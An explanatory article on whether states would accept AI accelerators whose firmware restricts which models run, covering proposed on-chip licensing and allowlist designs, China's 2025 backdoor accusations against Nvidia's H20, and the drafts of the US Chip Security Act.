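# Would states buy AI chips if a foreign party decided which models they run?

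## How could a chip decide which AI models run, and who would hold the keys?

Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Only a few firms can make advanced accelerators. TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States dominated advanced chip fabrication as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Most states that want accelerators therefore import them, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced ones to China. Researchers have also proposed building rules about AI into the chips themselves. The furthest-reaching proposal is a model allowlist, a list of the only models a chip will run. A government, a company or an international body outside the buyer's country could approve the models.

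There is no public evidence that any exported accelerator enforces such a list. Evidence on how buyer states would react comes from chip-tracking software, government conditions on exports, purchasing decisions, and other equipment that a foreign supplier still partly controls.

### Weights, firmware, signatures and licences

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called the model weights. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto AI chips, also called accelerators, and starts a workload, which is a particular job such as answering users or training the model further. The chips multiply arrays of numbers as the software directs, and nothing in that arithmetic identifies which model is running. A rule about which models may run therefore has to be enforced by something that controls the arithmetic.

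The natural place to restrict which models run is the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. The manufacturer normally signs the firmware digitally with a secret signing key. The chip needs only the matching public key to check that the manufacturer signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Under an arrangement called secure boot, the chip starts only with firmware that passes this check. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator, already has secure boot and keys fused into it at manufacture, as Ansari describes. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, which uses similar on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised applications.

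Remote attestation lets a distant party check which firmware a chip is running without trusting the computer around it. As the chip starts, it measures its own firmware and signs the measurements with a key that the hardware protects. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for facilities that guard model weights, would require accelerators to support this, so that someone about to send sensitive data knows that a genuine chip with authorised firmware will receive it.

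An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a valid one stops or slows down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a circuit-level design in which thousands of small "security blocks" sit across the accelerator, each controlling some essential piece of logic, such as addition or routing data. Each block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises use. The authoriser returns a licence signed for that number only, so nobody can reuse the licence. A valid licence adds to the block's usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip's results become useless. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

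Petrie chose a licence that expires over an "off" command because nobody can reliably deliver a command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The design is therefore fail-closed, meaning that the chip stops if it doesn't receive a new licence.

### One launch on an allowlisted chip

Suppose a state-owned data centre has imported accelerators that run only models on an allowlist, and its engineers want to run a new model. No known product works this way, but combining the published designs would give roughly the following sequence.

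At power-on, each chip checks the signature on its firmware. The hardware vendor typically approves that firmware (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*), so it could change everything the chip does after the check by signing a different version. The vendor's government could get the same result without its own key if the law lets it give the vendor orders. An international body could also take the vendor's place. Baker and colleagues suggest that revoking the vendor's key might transfer its authority to a chosen verifier. The owner has the least say. Under the CNAS design, a security module would block any chip with out-of-date firmware, so the owner could not even keep the old version.

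The engineers then load the weights, and the firmware computes a hash of them. A hash is a short number calculated from a file and used to identify it. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so the rule is strict. If the data centre adapts an approved model to its own language or medical records, the adapted model has a new hash and is not on the list until someone approves it.

The owner has the best chance to change the outcome at this stage, because the owner supplies the file and could disguise it. Baker and colleagues sketch a protocol in which the owner declares where in memory the weights and data will sit, and the chip's system software compares that declaration with the code and with the data moving through the machine. They list this check as an unsolved problem, because an owner could encode a forbidden model inside harmless-looking data. *Mechanisms to Verify International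 Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter arrangement, in which an international authority would certify whole operations, such as answering queries with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one type of Nvidia server, and would issue the low-level code for them. This would leave fewer places to hide a model, but it would give the authority a say over the owner's software as well as its models.

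The chip then runs the model only if the hash of its weights appears on the list, the list's signature is valid, and the list has not expired. Without an expiry date, an owner could keep using an old list that still included a withdrawn model. Whoever holds the signing key for the list decides which models can run, and that need not be the party that signs the firmware. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, puts the model's identity into the licence, along with a computing budget and a time window. It gives the key to a governance authority, which could be a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of representatives of whom a set number must agree. The chip can check such a licence offline and immediately enforce a decision that people made slowly elsewhere.

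A model whose hash is on the list runs until its permission lapses. If the hash is not listed, the model doesn't start, and the data centre can apply for approval, use other hardware or try to break the lock. The key holder can also stop an approved model by not renewing its permission. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough to repair a broken connection, so chips would stop within days of the last signature. The chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy of the signing key.

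Petrie's design also fixes the key holder when the chip is made, because the public key is part of the chip's wiring. This guards against later misconfiguration, but a buyer who falls out with the key holder cannot switch to another without replacing the chips. Petrie leaves the choice of key holder out of scope and mentions domestic regulators, or countries that belong to an international agreement, as options.

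### From locating a chip to choosing its work

The mildest form of outside control is location verification. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives after two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. The method is already in commercial use. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia introduced a requirement for neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to deploy its location software, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles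 at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always enough to show which side of a border a chip is on.

An outsider who can see what a chip does has more control over it. Today, such monitoring mostly covers machine health. According to Nvidia's developer documentation, the software agent in Fleet Intelligence collects readings from the GPUs, the host computer and the network, but cannot change the host's settings. Such readings can also reveal what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, though only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Baker and colleagues' "workload certificates", records signed by the chip, would go much further and show which model produced which output.

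A party can disable a chip without knowing what it is running, by requiring an operating licence. A missing licence can also slow the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a GPU without a current licence falls to 1% of its performance. Nvidia states that its GPUs contain no kill switches, hardware tracking technology or backdoors. Ansari says remote disabling still needs technical research and is politically "speculative", because many states would not accept such concentrated leverage.

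Deciding which models a chip can run is fundamentally different from knowing where it is. If an outside party knows only the chip's location, the owner can still run anything on it. If the chip turns up in the wrong country, the response comes through courts, sanctions or cancelled orders. With an allowlist, each new model stays unusable on the chip until someone abroad approves it. An allowlist can also block a single model, which a kill switch can't. Shutting down a country's data centres would be a public act and would do serious harm to both sides, whereas leaving one ministry's model off the list might attract little notice.

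The boundary is less firm than these descriptions suggest. A party that can see which model a chip runs, and can also let the chip's licence lapse, can threaten to stop the chip over any model it dislikes. That comes close to an allowlist, even without a written list. Designers can also separate the two powers. Baker and colleagues describe a version of licensing in which the owner's own chips issue the licences, and the outside verifier can watch this happen but cannot veto it.

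### Who has proposed workload control, and how feasible they think it is

The proposals come from researchers who study export controls and arms control, and none describes a product that buyers have asked for. The CNAS report of January 2024, the oldest discussed here, proposes a security module for chips, first to enforce American export controls and later to support international agreements on large-scale training and deployment. The module would block a chip that lacked valid firmware or, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. The firmware could then help enforce limits on use. The report estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. It cautions that existing features would need hardening first, because manufacturers did not design them to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

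Scher and Thiergart consider a different situation, in which governments such as those of the United States and China have agreed to limit dangerous AI development and each wants proof that the other complies. Several of the mechanisms they list amount to workload control.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licences on current chips | Stop chips whose signed permission has run out | Medium, 1–3 years |
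| Workload approval | Let a chip work only on jobs that a verifier has signed in advance | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Software and firmware restrictions | Permit only approved functions, for example training only on approved models | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Allowlist of operations | Run only code that an international authority has certified | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Blocklist of operations | Run anything except forbidden steps, such as the one that adjusts weights in training | Low, 2–15 years |

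"Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing technology in a year. The estimates also assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. For a buyer, the contrast between the last two rows matters more than the exact years. Forbidden calculations look much like permitted ones, so a chip that blocks a few dangerous operations is harder to build than one that runs only what an authority has cleared. This gives designers a reason to choose the second kind, which takes more decisions away from the owner.

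Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, use the term "compliance-locked" for chips that will not run workloads that break the agreed rules. In the simplest version, the chip reports its work in signed certificates and slows down unless the verifier keeps confirming that the reports are in order. They give no date for it. They expect the security features of current and next-generation chips to be inadequate for it, and think a fix could mean replacing millions of chips. They also warn that a lock that enforces rules is open to adversarial use, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

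Other authors have considered similar ideas. Petrie names licences valid only for specific model weights as future work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, consider a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip for use in international agreements. As far as anyone has disclosed, none of this has reached the market. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as lacking working prototypes, and *The Open-Weight Paradox*, from the same month, described full governance by the chip itself as not yet available for most hardware.

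CNAS argues that on-chip controls would permit narrower export rules aimed at particular users and uses, and Baker and colleagues make a similar point about replacing country-wide bans. The United States might then sell accelerators, with conditions attached, to states it now refuses to supply. Those states would otherwise get no American chips, but a state that can already buy unrestricted accelerators would only lose by accepting controlled ones.

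### Abuse of the control, and the right to decide

The security objection to an allowlisted chip is that someone may abuse the control. A government could order the key holder to stop signing during a crisis, or a thief could take the key. China made a similar complaint in July 2025, when it accused Nvidia of building tracking and remote shutdown into its chips. Nvidia denied this, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. Chinese media drew on the CNAS report in the same dispute. Published designs, inspections and well-guarded keys can all weaken the objection. The same mechanism can also protect a chip's owner. In a later text, CNAS (2024) praises Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that helps to deter theft by admitting only legitimate firmware and operating systems.

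The sovereignty objection is that an outside party has the right to decide which models run, even if it never abuses that right. Even if the chip had no flaws, the list were public, and the key holder had approved every application so far, the buyer state would still have to apply. Better engineering would not remove this requirement and could strengthen the objection, because an unbreakable lock leaves the owner no way around a refusal. Giving the buyer the signing key would fully meet the objection, but it would also end the outside control that the chip was designed to provide. Some proposals would share the key among several states as a compromise.

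The word "backdoor" tends to blur the objection to unauthorized access with the objection to foreign control. Strictly, a backdoor is access or control that the owner has not agreed to or does not know about. An allowlist written into the sales contract does not fit that definition, because the buyer knows about it and has agreed to it. CNAS insists that on-chip governance requires no insecure back doors. A government could accept that and still be unwilling to ask a foreign authority which models its own hospitals may run.

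## What did China accuse Nvidia of in 2025, and on what evidence?

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials and state media accused Nvidia of selling China an AI chip, the H20, that someone in the United States could track and switch off. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market after Washington tightened its export restrictions in late 2023. The accusers relied mainly on American proposals for controlling chips and published no examination of the H20, so the dispute is weak evidence about the chip itself, though it is good evidence of what one large buyer state fears from foreign chips.

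### A ban, a reversal and a summons

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the administration hoped to keep China dependent on American AI technology, which conflicted with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Nvidia soon ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC. Asia Times put the value of those chips at about $3.6 billion.

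Chinese opinion on the H20 chip's return was mixed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), scepticism rose sharply after two US cabinet members, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, publicly called the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and suggested that selling it could slow the growth of Huawei, a Chinese maker of rival chips. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that it had asked for the ban to end.

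On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, posted a warning on its official WeChat account. It said some foreign chips, smart devices and software might contain backdoors deliberately built in during design or manufacture. The maker could then send a signal to turn on a camera or microphone, or to collect chosen data in the background. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential posts use domestic chips and operating systems, and recommended regular updates and checks for unusual network traffic. The warning was about foreign technology in general, and its examples suit phones and office computers better than data-centre accelerators.

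Ten days later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and submit supporting material. The CAC justified the summons by saying that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was mature. It did not name the experts or describe any test, faulty code or incident.

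English versions of the accusation differ in strength. Geopolitechs translates the first ground as Nvidia's chips "have been exposed for having serious security issues", and the translation in Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* is about as strong. The state news agency Xinhua was more cautious in its English report, carried by China Daily as *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), writing that the chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks.

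Journalists also read the third ground differently. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the CAC asserted that tracking and shutdown technology was built into the H20. Tang's (2025) Associated Press article, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported the narrower claim that Nvidia had developed mature technology of this kind. Nvidia could have done so without putting the technology into the H20, so the narrower claim leaves open whether the chip contains it.

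### What a summons means in Chinese law

A summons (*yuetan*) is a compulsory talk with a regulator, and Chinese law does not typically treat it as a penalty. The CAC cited three laws, and Geopolitechs sets out the relevant articles. Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law lets authorities at provincial level or above summon the head of a network operator when they discover a significant security risk or an incident. Article 44 of the Data Security Law gives regulators a similar power over anyone whose data processing poses a significant risk. Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law does the same for the handling of personal information, and also lets officials order an outside audit.

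Officials can use each of the three powers when they discover a significant risk, which is far easier to assert than a backdoor. The articles do not require them to publish what they discovered. The summons therefore shows that the regulator was concerned, or wanted to appear so, and it left Nvidia to supply the proof.

The possible fines were tiny compared with a $3.6 billion chip order. Under Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to deal with security flaws in its products first receives a warning and an order to correct them. If it refuses, or if harm follows, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $70,000).

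A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much greater threat to Nvidia than a summons to explain itself. A review ends in a ruling, and a product that fails can lose its most important customers. China created its review system in April 2020. Any of the thirteen participating ministries and agencies can raise a product that it believes affects or may affect national security. The review office then needs approval from the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission before it starts a review.

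The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of "critical information infrastructure", mainly government agencies and state-owned enterprises, had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains. Private companies outside this category also became wary. Micron lost enough Chinese revenue that the American commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader raised the matter with Beijing.

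Nvidia had not reached that stage. Chinese officials did not mention a cybersecurity review when they issued the summons, and in mid-August *China ups pressure on Nvidia over chip security, fueling cyber review risks*, from the regulatory news service MLex, still described one only as a growing risk. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the Chinese authorities discouraged some companies from using the H20 that summer, but they did so through notices to individual firms, not a published ruling.

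### Nvidia's denial and the August article

Nvidia denied the accusation on the day of the summons, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which it also argued that built-in controls would endanger every user. It issued the statement in Chinese a day later, according to Caixin. The denial was categorical but included no test results that a Chinese customer could check. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had already demanded "convincing security proofs".

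On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a technical case against the chip. The English version on the website of the brokerage Futu, Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), is a machine translation, so its exact wording is unreliable. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, confirms that Yuyuan Tantian is linked to CCTV and that it claimed a hardware backdoor could shut down Nvidia's chips. The article described three ways to do this.

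The first uses the chip's power supply circuitry. A manufacturer could hide an extra circuit there that is triggered by something such as a number of hours in use or a certain temperature or voltage. The circuit would then cut power to the processor or push the voltage to a level at which the chip malfunctions. Petrie preferred expiring licences because offline chips are hard to reach, but this circuit would work without a network connection.

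As an example, the writers suggested that chips sold to China could stop working after 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous use. Chinese buyers had been receiving H20s before the April ban, so a timer that short would have stopped chips across the country by August, and nobody reported such failures. But normal operation so far doesn't rule out a timer set for several years, or a trigger that responds only to a rare pattern of voltages.

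The second method changes the firmware that starts the chip, so that at power-on it would check a condition such as the chip's location or authorisation. If the check failed, the firmware could stop the chip from starting, disable some features or slow it down. This is technically plausible because it resembles the operating licences that American researchers had proposed, and Nvidia's related H100 already accepts only signed firmware. The writers added that the H20 went almost exclusively to China, so activating such a function would do little damage elsewhere.

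The third method uses software updates. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and need new drivers to use its latest features. An update could activate a hidden function in the hardware or contain the backdoor itself. If the machine is connected to the internet, such software could report the machine's location, copy files or record keystrokes. A security specialist at the Chinese company Qi'anxin told the account that software, alone or combined with hardware, was the most flexible approach because hardware backdoors are costly.

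The update method is the hardest to dismiss, because it requires no secret circuit and could affect chips that were clean when they left the factory. Ma and Wu (2025), in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少*, report that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told the newspaper *Global Times* that graphics drivers are so complex, and change so often, that customers can rarely check every update in full. Three weeks earlier, the Ministry of State Security had recommended regular updates as a defence against backdoors, so buyers face a risk whether or not they update.

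Chinese experts also pointed to precedents. Zhou described how an American intelligence agency had planted malicious code in the firmware of new hard disks without the manufacturer's cooperation. If that can happen, Nvidia could honestly deny the accusation and still be wrong. Qi'anxin cited the Management Engine, a small separate controller in Intel's chipsets. In 2017, Russian researchers found an undocumented switch that turned this controller off. The switch is a precedent for hidden functions in commercial hardware, but not for remote control of a customer's machine.

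Besides raising security concerns, the August article complained that the H20 had only about 20% of the H100's computing power and fell short of a Chinese energy-efficiency standard. It concluded that consumers could choose not to buy a chip that was neither green, nor advanced, nor safe. The security part of this argument against buying the H20 would be just as strong if the backdoor were only a possibility.

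### The American report behind the accusation

Yuyuan Tantian cited *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report that proposed on-chip controls, as evidence that Washington had a plan. Yuyuan Tantian attributed four functions to these controls, some of which the report's published summary supports more closely than others.

| Function in the August article | Closest proposal in the CNAS summary |
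|---|---|
| Licence locking: after a violation, the manufacturer stops renewing the chip's licence and the chip stops working | Operating licences that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically |
| Tracking: timed replies to several servers show roughly where the chip is, and the chip can refuse to work outside set regions | A way to track who owns data-centre chips, with some physical inspections |
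| Monitoring: hardware records the chip's state, its training jobs and the amount of computation | "Verification", in which users make claims about their work that others can check without seeing sensitive data |
| Restrictions: limits on use in large clusters, protection of sensitive data, and permission to run only approved code or models | Firmware that could help enforce unspecified "limits on the uses of these chips" |

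The August article matches CNAS's proposal most closely on licences. CNAS would let a regulator withhold a licence from an owner who had acquired a chip in breach of export rules or refused a legally required check. The article's description of monitoring leaves out the privacy protection that CNAS treats as essential.

The fourth function, a model allowlist, is the only part of the dispute that involves control over models. The CAC's statement covered only tracking and shutdown. The CNAS summary does not mention approved models, though an allowlist would be one way to limit a chip's uses. Chinese state media had therefore described model allowlists to a domestic audience as a kind of American backdoor before anyone had offered China a chip with one.

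CNAS rejects the label "backdoor". It argues that on-chip governance doesn't need secret monitoring or insecure backdoors, and works better with operating licences and privacy-preserving verification. CNAS is right under the strict meaning of "backdoor", as long as the chip's owner knows about these controls and has agreed to them. Yuyuan Tantian used the word more broadly, for any control held by Americans. In December 2024, CNAS acknowledged that hardware mechanisms of this broad type include both desirable and undesirable designs.

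Yuyuan Tantian also presented the report as something the United States had systematically designed. But CNAS is a think tank, and its report asks the White House to set up a working group, which would be unnecessary if the government already had such a programme. Yuyuan Tantian claimed that Nvidia's chips already had most of the necessary functions, some of them inactive. The report says that leading firms sell chips with "many of the features needed", but that current AI chips have only some components of its proposed design.

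Other passages give a Chinese reader better grounds for concern. CNAS suggests that, in the short term, firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to chips already planned for export to places with a high risk of smuggling. It adds that once the most powerful chips have the features, governments could wait to use them and still respond quickly to new threats. A buyer could reasonably conclude that a chip delivered with no active restrictions might acquire some later.

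The writers connected the report to the H20 only by inferring a motive. CNAS recommends promising chip firms easier access to export markets, including looser rules for "lower-risk customers in China", if they add security features. Because Washington had just let the H20 back into China, the writers suggested that Nvidia might have made such a bargain. They offered no evidence of one, and Bessent and Lutnick had publicly explained the decision differently, saying that the chip was not advanced and that selling it could hold back Huawei.

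### Possible, proposed and proven

The CAC's unnamed American experts may have been people quoted in the press that spring. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, published on 5 May 2025, Representative Bill Foster said that the technology for tracking chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed with him.

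Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a proper export licence, but this idea was much less developed. Reuters described it as more technologically complex than location checks, and Foster said it was time to ask chip makers, "How would you actually implement this?" Yuyuan Tantian reported that Foster considered both tracking and remote shutdown mature, though Foster had not described shutdown that way to Reuters.

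Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight followed in the House on 15 May with a bill that would require location verification, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Congress had not acted on either bill when the CAC summoned Nvidia. A proposal to require location verification in future exports does not show that earlier chips have it. If anything, it suggests that the sponsors thought existing chips could not yet verify their location.

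Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told Reuters that the American agency enforcing export controls had "no idea" which chips to investigate once they had gone overseas. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank IAPS, treated remote lock-down as a future option that would depend on new on-chip mechanisms. There could still have been a secret programme that Fist and IAPS knew nothing about, but their accounts also undercut the claim that American experts had revealed a working shutdown function.

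China's case was stronger on tracking. Asia Times reported that some IT experts had said Nvidia could locate its chips using its management software and each chip's unique serial number. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track products after sale. It has since released location software for its GPUs, and it now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use it. The CAC's experts were therefore broadly right that tracking was feasible. But software that an operator knowingly installs is not a backdoor, and its later release does not show that the H20 was secretly reporting its location in 2025.

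Two weeks after the summons, on 13 August 2025, Reuters reported covert American tracking by a different method. It said US authorities had secretly put location trackers in certain shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to reach China illegally. The report, reprinted as Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), relied on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) says the devices were in the packaging and sometimes inside servers from Dell and Super Micro. The American government had not publicly acknowledged the practice, according to TechCentral.ie's *US government uses tracking techniques to combat AI chip smuggling* (2025), so the claim rests on Reuters' sources.

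If Reuters' sources were right, American agencies were willing to hide trackers in computing equipment and could reach it before delivery, which makes that part of the Chinese suspicion more credible. But the trackers followed a box or a server. They were separate from the accelerator and could not disable it. Investigators used them only on selected shipments at risk of smuggling, whereas Nvidia could sell the H20 to China legally. Their use is also some evidence against a universal tracker inside Nvidia's chips, because investigators with access to one would have had less need to hide devices in the packaging.

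No one has publicly shown that the H20 contains a backdoor. In August 2025 Ma and Wu reported that Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, thought outsiders could not quickly verify Nvidia's denial, because most of the design is secret and the key drivers and firmware are closed. That fairly explains why no proof appeared within two weeks of the summons. But by December 2026 Chinese laboratories had had sixteen more months, and no Chinese authority is publicly known to have released a technical finding against the chip. The lack of a published finding does not clear the H20, because a government might keep such a discovery secret and even a careful search could miss a dormant circuit. Without one, though, the accusation rests on what the United States could do and what some Americans wanted to do.

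Later Chinese commentary relied on the same kind of argument. In a Xinhua commentary of 17 August 2025, Zeng (2025) based the case on the American bill, which would supposedly open the way to disabling chips remotely. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that when Chinese commentators later debated whether to buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, opponents stressed the danger of depending on a supplier whose government could cut off access. Washington had already stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 through an export rule, which required no hidden circuit in the chip.

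## What would the Chip Security Act require, and is it a kill switch?

The Chip Security Act is the American bill that Xinhua's commentator treated as a step towards disabling chips remotely. It would make the US Department of Commerce require some proof that smugglers have not diverted exported AI chips. No published version orders a kill switch, but the version before Congress when China summoned Nvidia in July 2025 would have let the Secretary of Commerce impose one later without another vote. The 2026 drafts make that much harder. None of them had become law by 4 December 2026.

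### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried two ways to pass the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it as a standalone bill on 26 March 2026. The bill tracker in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists a vote of 42 to 0 and no later action. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote instead, but also reports support from both parties.

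The other route is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets American defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members like to attach other bills to it. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks's website, senators planned in July 2026 to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the Senate's version. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chip-making equipment. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

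On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A day later, congressional leaders had still not released the text of the defence package, so the Act's final wording was not public. Faisal says the Act would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the drafts of 2026 better than the original bill.

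Both chambers must still pass the package, and the president must sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, gave an up to 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Exporters would have no new duty on the day the package became law. If the final text keeps the deadline in the 2026 drafts, Commerce would have until about December 2027 to impose the first requirement.

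### How the drafts changed

The main provision of the *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or a physical safeguard, as long as it was feasible when the Act became law. Export licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or had been tampered with.

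The bill goes beyond location by requiring the Secretary to study, within a year, which further mechanisms to add. The study would have to cover "workload verification methods", which check what job a chip is doing, and methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The mechanisms could serve any foreign policy or national security objective the Secretary considered appropriate. If the Secretary judges one suitable, the Secretary "shall" require it on covered exports within two years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, from the same month, is almost identical but gives the Secretary of Defense no part in the study.

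House drafters soon loosened the main requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text dated 15 July, two weeks before China summoned Nvidia, allowed stock checks and company certifications as alternatives to electronic location checks. By the end of August, a draft amendment to the previous year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) set a deadline of one year instead of 180 days.

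The committee kept the longer deadline in March 2026, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but quotes the committee's text at length. The fullest later text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, who sponsored the House bill, offered the amendment for inclusion in a larger bill.

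| | Introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip | The same, in line with the results of an initial Commerce study |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Compulsory | At the Secretary's choice |
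| Study of further mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years | Due after two years, then yearly for three |
| If the Secretary finds a further mechanism appropriate | Must require it | May require it | May require it |
| Clause on kill switches | No | Probably | Yes |

The second row of the table matters most to a buyer. The original bill would have required someone to establish where each chip was. The 2026 drafts require only showing that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern". This means a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. An inspector can show this by counting the chips in a data centre, which requires no new function on the chip.

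Huizenga's amendment allows periodic on-site audits, periodic attestations by a trusted company, timed location checks against a server, and any other method that gives the Secretary significant confidence. The Secretary chooses among these methods and may set different rules for different regions and companies. The Secretary may also waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and if foreign suppliers are selling enough comparable chips.

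A state that wants its own data centre has fewer options than the list suggests. The attestation method requires an American-headquartered company or its subsidiary to keep continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud provider with a data centre in Malaysia could use this method, but a ministry that bought chips to run them itself could not, and would probably face visiting auditors or timed checks instead. Attestation needs the least new technology, but it leaves an American company running the machines, and that company could refuse to run a model even without a lock on the chip.

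### The clause on kill switches

Supporters of the Act cite one clause in response to the kill-switch charge. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill that was online by December 2025, quotes the clause as proof that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. In the June amendment, the clause provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" impose "any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered product, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means preventing a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

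Neither bill of May 2025 contains this clause, nor do the passages that Rehman quotes from the March text. But supporters were already citing it three months earlier and Huizenga included it in June, so the committee probably approved it. When the text of the defence package appears, one of the first things to check will be whether the clause is still there.

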